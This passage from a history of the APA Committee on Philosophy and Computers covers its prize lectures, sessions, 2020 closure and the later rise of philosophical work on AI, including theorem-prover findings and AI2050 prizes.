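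The exception for descriptions allowed the paradox to return. Given any property G that everything has, we can define a new property that *x* has when the object that is identical to *x*, and encodes a property it doesn't exemplify, has G. Since everything has G, *x* lacks the new property only if the description picks out nothing. The description picks out something exactly when *x* encodes a property that *x* doesn't exemplify, so the new property applies to the same things as K.

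Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta explain the repair in *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019). The theory already allowed descriptions that pick out nothing, and it now also allows expressions that look like names of properties but don't name any. One can still write down the definition of K, but no such property exists, so the argument fails at its first step. According to the 2017 paper, the revision sacrifices no important theorems.

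People did much of this work, since they had to notice that something was wrong and find out why. In another case that Kirchner and colleagues describe, the theorem prover LEO-II did more by itself. It found that the axioms in Kurt Gödel's unedited notes for a proof of God's existence were inconsistent. Gödel's definition of an essence let a thing have an essence that it didn't exemplify, and philosophers had missed the resulting contradiction. Fitelson and Zalta had done similar work on a simpler system and found an error in a theorem about Plato's Forms that Zalta and a co-author had left as an exercise for readers.

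These are real corrections of a kind that philosophers are bad at making by hand, but they are limited to logic. A proof assistant can show that a theory of abstract objects contradicts itself, but a consistent theory may still be false, and its consistency gives someone who doesn't believe in abstract objects no reason to start.

### Gramelsberger on the origin of the digital

Gabriele Gramelsberger, who won the prize for 2023, lectured at the Eastern meeting in New York on 9 January 2025, more than four years after the committee was scheduled to close. Robin Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming who had interviewed Rapaport for the newsletter in 2018, chaired the session. Kasprowicz's *Towards a Philosophy of Digitality* gives a full account of the lecture and how people responded. He wrote it for the research centre that Gramelsberger directs, so it is favourable to her.

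Gramelsberger argued that the digital began in modern philosophy, long before digital machines existed. In his *Discourse on the Method* of 1637, René Descartes described thinking as a series of separate steps, in which we split a large problem into smaller ones and deal with them in order. She found the same conception in the General Problem Solver, an early AI program by Newell and Simon. Leibniz added a symbolic language in which people could carry out the steps as a calculation. Once thinking consists of operating on symbols by rules, a machine can do it, and in the nineteenth century Charles Babbage set out to build such a machine.

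This helps explain why early AI took the form it did, but it is less clear that Descartes was the origin. Rapaport's history of algorithms goes back to Babylonian mathematics and to Euclid, whose constructions are also series of separate steps. Gramelsberger's claim is stronger if it is about the idea that *thinking* is a step-by-step procedure, rather than about such procedures in general. Even then, a resemblance between Descartes and Newell and Simon doesn't show that he influenced them.

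The second half of Gramelsberger's lecture was about smartphones, of which she said there are more than five billion. Digital devices use separate symbols, as writing does, but unlike writing they trigger feelings in their users before the users have paid attention to anything. She thought that this keeps people in a loop of reacting and producing more data, often for private companies. She drew on the philosopher Helmuth Plessner, who called human beings "eccentric" because they can step back from their own position, and she feared that they were losing this ability.

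Zed Adams, of the New School, responded with questions about how the analog relates to the digital, what a copy is in a digital age, and how to describe the emotional pull of smartphones. The audience questioned the distinction between affect and emotion, on which the argument relies, because people who are aware of the feelings their phones produce are better able to step back from them.

### Few sessions on ethics

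There is much less evidence of sessions on ethics than on consciousness or computation, and no clear case of a committee session mainly about machine ethics, the study of how machines should behave and whether they could be moral agents. The Barwise lecture by James Moor, of Dartmouth College, may have been on this subject. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, defended robot ethics as a legitimate and important field of research. The newsletter printed this article, as it later printed Rapaport's lecture, so it could be the text of Moor's lecture, but this is unconfirmed.

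Moor's magazine article *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* starts from almost the same thesis and sorts machines by the role ethics plays in them. Some machines simply have good or bad effects, like the robot jockeys that replaced boys in camel races in Qatar. Others, such as autopilots, have safety built into their design. An "explicit ethical agent" would reason about what it ought to do. A "full ethical agent" would also have the consciousness and free will that we usually attribute to people. The classification lets researchers work on explicit ethical agents without first settling whether a machine could be conscious.

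Roxanne Kurtz's paper on avatars, the figures that represent people in virtual worlds, came from an APA meeting. The APA newsletter published it as "My Avatar, My Choice", and the fall 2016 issue has a response by Scott Forschler, "The Nature of Avatars", and a rejoinder by Kurtz. Boltuc introduces the exchange as a debate about the "moral and ontological status of avatars" but doesn't summarise Forschler's objection. From his title, Forschler seems to have questioned what Kurtz took an avatar to be. That would matter ethically because interfering with an avatar is something like interfering with a person's body if the avatar is part of them, but closer to damaging their property if it is only a picture or a tool.

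Guarini was also organizing a session on data ethics for the 2019 Pacific meeting. He gave no speakers or title, and it is unclear whether the session took place.

The newsletter covered this area more than the sessions did. The same fall 2016 issue has a paper by Sean Welsh on how to formalise hard moral choices for robots, including the trolley problem, which asks whether one may save several people by diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills someone else. Guarini's own paper in the issue is about care robots. He worried that if we leave too much caregiving to them, we will lose what caring for those close to us does for our lives and characters.

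## Did the sessions bring AI into mainstream philosophy?

By 2025, work on AI was winning APA prizes that were not reserved for it. The American Philosophical Association announced the awards for the second half of that year on its blog. Linda Eggert, of Oxford, won the Frank Chapman Sharp Memorial Prize for work on the ethics of defensive harm and autonomous weapons, and one of the four winning entries in the op-ed contest argued that ChatGPT doesn't "hallucinate" but bullshits. The committee had put AI on APA programmes well before this, so it is tempting to give it some of the credit. Set out as an argument, the case for doing so is:

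1. The committee's sessions reached philosophers who did not already work on computing.
2. The speakers were people whom those philosophers took seriously.
3. The papers circulated after the meetings, and other philosophers used them.
4. Philosophers' later interest in AI grew partly out of this exposure.
5. So the sessions helped bring AI into mainstream philosophy.

The fourth premise, the causal one, is by far the hardest to support. A famous philosopher could have lectured to a full room and published the lecture without affecting what the profession did next.

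### How many people the sessions reached

The best year for measuring the committee's share of the programme is 2017, when the APA's blog listed every committee's sessions at all three divisional meetings. *Committee-Sponsored Sessions at the APA 2017 Eastern Division Meeting* has 18 entries. The only one from the Committee on Philosophy and Computers is the Barwise Prize session, scheduled for 2 p.m. on the Thursday, at the same time as the Kant Lecture. *Committee-Sponsored Sessions at the APA 2017 Central Division Meeting* has 12 entries, and *Committee-Sponsored Sessions at the APA 2017 Pacific Division Meeting* has 26, or 24 if the three-day Carus Lectures count once. None of these came from the committee, so it had one of the year's 56 entries.

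That was a quiet year. In the fall 2017 newsletter of the American Philosophical Association, Boltuc wrote that it was "exciting to see the committee being so active again", with a session planned for each of the 2018 meetings. Guarini later called those three sessions well attended. Even if the committee had held three sessions a year for all thirteen of Boltuc's years as editor, which it did not, it would have held only 39. At about twenty people each, the number the reporter counted in Baltimore in 2007, total attendance would have been fewer than 800, probably with many people counted more than once.

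At least some of the people who attended were already specialists. In the fall 2018 newsletter of the American Philosophical Association, Guarini and Boltuc wrote that members of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy and the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology had attended the committee's sessions. They counted this in the committee's favour, and it does support the view that the sessions helped build a community, but it is weaker evidence that they reached anyone new. Guarini also invited the newsletter's readers to the 2018 sessions, and they presumably already had some interest in computing.

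The 2012 panel in Chicago is the session most likely to have reached a wider audience. Three of its four announced speakers, Ned Block, Terry Horgan and Robert Van Gulick, are known for their work on the mind in general. The crowd, which spilled onto the floor, had probably come to hear about consciousness, and some may have had little previous interest in machines.

### The standing of the speakers

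The speakers had strong reputations. According to an announcement on Logic List, a mailing list for logicians, the early winners of the Barwise Prize were Patrick Suppes in 2002, followed by Daniel Dennett, Deborah Johnson, Hubert Dreyfus, James Moor and, in 2007, David Chalmers. Luciano Floridi, known for his philosophy of information, was to give his lecture at the Eastern meeting in New York in December 2009. Dennett and Chalmers were among the most widely read philosophers of mind, and even philosophers with no interest in computers would have known their names.

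Winners such as Dreyfus and Dennett were famous before the committee chose them. The prize recognizes a career, and Dreyfus had published *What Computers Can't Do*, his attack on the ambitions of early AI, more than thirty years before he won. Philosophers who wanted to know what he or Dennett thought about AI could already read their books. The committee gained prestige from its winners, and the prize perhaps made the subject look more respectable to colleagues who doubted it, but it can hardly have introduced the profession to the winners' ideas.

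The committee's last choice, Aaron Sloman of the University of Birmingham, was less familiar to philosophers. He won the prize for 2020. According to the American Philosophical Association's *Aaron Sloman Awarded the 2020 Barwise Prize*, he considers himself primarily a philosopher, but most of his influence had been in computer science and AI. Sloman holds that the human mind depends on the brain's particular chemistry as well as on computation, and that a conscious machine would not have to be organised like a human mind. These views bear directly on the committee's panels, and he had published in its newsletter. Still, his career is an example of a philosopher influencing AI researchers rather than bringing AI to philosophers.

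### What became of the papers

Several papers from APA meetings drew replies. The easiest replies to trace appeared in the newsletter. Scott Forschler answered Roxanne Kurtz's paper on avatars there, and Selmer Bringsjord answered William Rapaport on computer science.

The newsletter's other papers could also draw replies there years later. In the fall 2016 issue, Ron Chrisley and Aaron Sloman discussed at length an article on qualia, the felt qualities of experience, by Gilbert Harman that Boltuc had printed in spring 2007. Some philosophers argue that qualia don't exist because nothing could be as private and indescribable as they are supposed to be. Chrisley and Sloman replied that qualia may exist without having those properties, and compared their own account with Harman's. This was serious work on a central problem in the philosophy of mind by people who were also interested in robots.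 But there is no sign that Harman's article began as a talk at a committee session, and a reply in the same newsletter reached much the same readers.

Boltuc knew that his American Philosophical Association newsletter was unusual. Introducing the spring 2017 issue, he described a paper on robots and consciousness as being on the border between science and philosophy, on the science side. He called two shorter articles, one about Kant, closer to philosophy "the way most departments of philosophy view it".

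Rapaport's Barwise lecture, printed in the same issue, had a better chance of reaching general readers. Boltuc recommended it as the opening text for a class on the philosophy of computing. But Rapaport had been teaching this material since 2004, and the lecture summarised one chapter of a textbook whose draft was free online, so a student could easily have found his definition of computer science there rather than through the APA. Similarly, people who cite Gualtiero Piccinini's later chapter on mind uploading may never have heard of the session where he gave a talk on the subject.

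Rapaport also mentioned a change in the discipline. When he designed his course, few people were discussing its two ethical questions, about trusting computers' decisions and building intelligent machines. By 2017 both were at the forefront of debate, and he thought automated vehicles had made the first urgent. If he was right, the technology itself did much to create the interest, and philosophers would have taken up the question even without a committee.

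### The closure

In 2016 the APA asked the committee to examine its charge, which was still about the use of computers in the profession. Guarini, the new chair, asked newsletter readers for suggestions by the end of the year, and for opinions on the committee's name. The committee had been arguing about the charge since at least 2006. It never finished a revision, and Guarini and Boltuc blamed this on "the large number of good ideas".

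By fall 2018 the APA had scheduled the committee to dissolve on 30 June 2020. The two men still published a draft of a new charge, in a letter that they admitted readers might see as "a last ditch effort of sorts". Under the draft, the committee would provide forums for the "critical and creative examination" of information, computation, computers and related technologies such as robots. It would use them to enrich philosophical research and teaching, and "to reach beyond philosophy to enrich other discourses", academic or not.

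They presented the draft as a description of what the committee already did. They argued mainly that the old charge had left out the original work in the sessions and the newsletter. They also argued that the subject needs several disciplines, so a philosopher who wonders whether a computer could be conscious should talk to psychologists and computer scientists. This was a reasonable case for keeping the committee, but they did not claim that the sessions had changed what other philosophers worked on, which would have been a strong argument to make to the APA if they could have shown it.

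Their letter doesn't give the APA's reasons. The fullest account of those reasons concerns the Committee on Philosophy and Law, which closed at the same time. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter asked about that closure in a May 2020 blog post, Leiter Reports' *Why did the APA Board terminate the "Committee on Philosophy and Law"* (2020). Alexander Guerrero, a former member, had heard that the committee's purpose was to connect philosophers with lawyers and law schools. Its sessions had drifted towards ordinary philosophy of law, which already had a secure place in philosophy departments, so the need for a separate committee was less clear.

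The law committee's outgoing chair replied that the decision was "sprung on us with no warning at all". The board had voted to wind down the committees on law and on computers and, as far as the outgoing chair could remember, the one on medicine, without asking the law committee for its views. When pressed, the board said, much as Guerrero had, that the law committee was no longer needed. The committee's members and last three chairs signed a letter of protest and got a discussion with the board's chair, on the understanding that the decision would stand. The outgoing chair thought ending the committee was a poor way to save money, because the committee cost the APA almost nothing beyond space for two sessions at each meeting.

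This recollection comes from someone who was angry enough to let a membership of more than twenty years lapse, and it is mainly about law, but it fits what happened to the computers committee. Guarini and Boltuc wrote that they hoped to show "there is still a need for the committee", which sounds like an answer to the same objection. The recollection also makes their unfinished charge a less likely cause of the closure. So does the fact that the board closed the law committee too, even though it had six sessions on the 2017 lists and the computers committee had one.

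It is unclear what "no longer needed" would have meant for the computers committee. The board may have concluded from the committee's old charge that philosophers no longer needed a committee to tell them about word processors and websites. Or it may have thought that the philosophy of computing, like the philosophy of law, could now get on to the main programme without a committee. The second reason would imply that the subject had already entered mainstream philosophy by 2018, though not that the committee was responsible.

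### After 2020

The closure appears to have gone ahead. Daily Nous' *Who Serves on Which APA Committees?* (2025) lists six standing committees and fourteen others, and none of the twenty covers computers, law or medicine. Most deal with the profession, teaching, or particular groups of philosophers.

The Barwise Prize survived, but it is unclear who now chooses the winner. The American Philosophical Association's *Gualtiero Piccinini has won the 2018 Barwise Prize* (2019) names the committee as the selecting body, as does the announcement of Sloman's prize. The association's *APA announces Spring 2021 prize winners* (2021) gives only the name of the next winner, Ben Goertzel of SingularityNET, and *APA announces Fall 2022 prize winners* (2022) does the same for John Etchemendy of Stanford. The later announcements, through those for the logician Dana Scott in 2025 and Shannon Vallor of the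 Edinburgh Futures Institute in 2026, also omit the selecting body. The Committee on Lectures, Publications, and Research is a plausible guess, because it sponsored most of the prize lectures on the 2017 lists and still exists.

Guarini wrote in 2018 that conversations had begun about continuing the committee's work in some other form. The Barwise session, held in New York in January 2025, is one part of that work that continued. According to Kasprowicz, the audience there asked how philosophers can describe the cultural impact of technologies such as AI.

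By then AI could reach APA programmes without the committee's sessions. In January 2023 Chalmers used his presidential address to the Eastern Division to ask whether thinking requires senses, with large language models as a main example. He argued that it doesn't, so a model's lack of senses would not show that it can't think. A presidential address is one of the most mainstream events at an APA meeting. Chalmers had won the Barwise Prize sixteen years earlier, but he didn't need the committee to interest him in AI, because he had trained in an AI research group as a doctoral student.

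The APA also began to give AI2050 Prizes for philosophical work on AI, one for early-career researchers and one for established researchers. The American Philosophical Association's *APA announces Fall 2024 prize winners* (2024) lists Brian Hedden and Deborah Hellman as winners, both for papers on how to measure whether an algorithm is fair. In 2025 Mathias Risse won for a chapter on moral status and political membership in a future with advanced AI, and Raphaël Millière won for a paper on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Associate Professor Raphaël Millière awarded APA AI2050 Prize for Early Career Researchers*, Millière argues that current training can reinforce superficial habits of response in language models. Developers want a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms can conflict, and people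 with bad intentions can exploit the conflict.

Most of this work has little in common with the committee's sessions. The documented sessions on AI were mainly about consciousness and computation, and the committee's one known plan for a session on data ethics, in 2019, may not have been carried out. Risse's question about moral status is closest to the committee's interests, because whether a machine deserves moral consideration may depend on whether it is conscious. The papers on fairness have a different background. Hellman's appeared in the *Virginia Law Review* in June 2020, the month the committee was due to close, and belongs to a debate among lawyers, computer scientists and moral philosophers about algorithms that were already in use. If the sessions had been an important source of the later interest, the later work would probably resemble them more.

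Robin Zebrowski, a cognitive scientist at Beloit College who has worked on the metaphysics of AI since the mid-1990s, doubts that AI is new to philosophy. In the American Philosophical Association's *Embracing the Mad Science of Machine Consciousness* (2024), she compared the current discussion to "watching a discipline that's forgotten its history". When she was an undergraduate at Rutgers, philosophy, psychology and AI were almost completely blended. Since then, she thinks, cognitive science has become mostly psychology, and a preference for quantitative data has pushed out questions about consciousness. A member of an online group told her that their school had rejected a joint degree in philosophy and computer science because the two fields were not relevant to each other. She suggested pointing out that Alan Turing published his most famous paper on machine intelligence in *Mind*, a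 leading philosophy journal, in 1950.

Her complaint counts against the claim about the sessions in two ways. If philosophers had been publishing on AI since 1950 and were deeply involved with it in the 1990s, the committee could at most have helped to bring the subject back. And she thinks philosophers lost touch with AI during a period that includes most of the years when the committee held its sessions, so the sessions didn't prevent the loss. She wants researchers who study the mind to drop the label "AI" and return to "machine consciousness", which was the title of the committee's 2018 panel at the Central meeting. Yet she doesn't mention the committee in her article, which appeared on the APA's own blog. Hers is only one person's account, and Rutgers, with its Center for Cognitive Science, may have been an unusually good place to see the fields working together.
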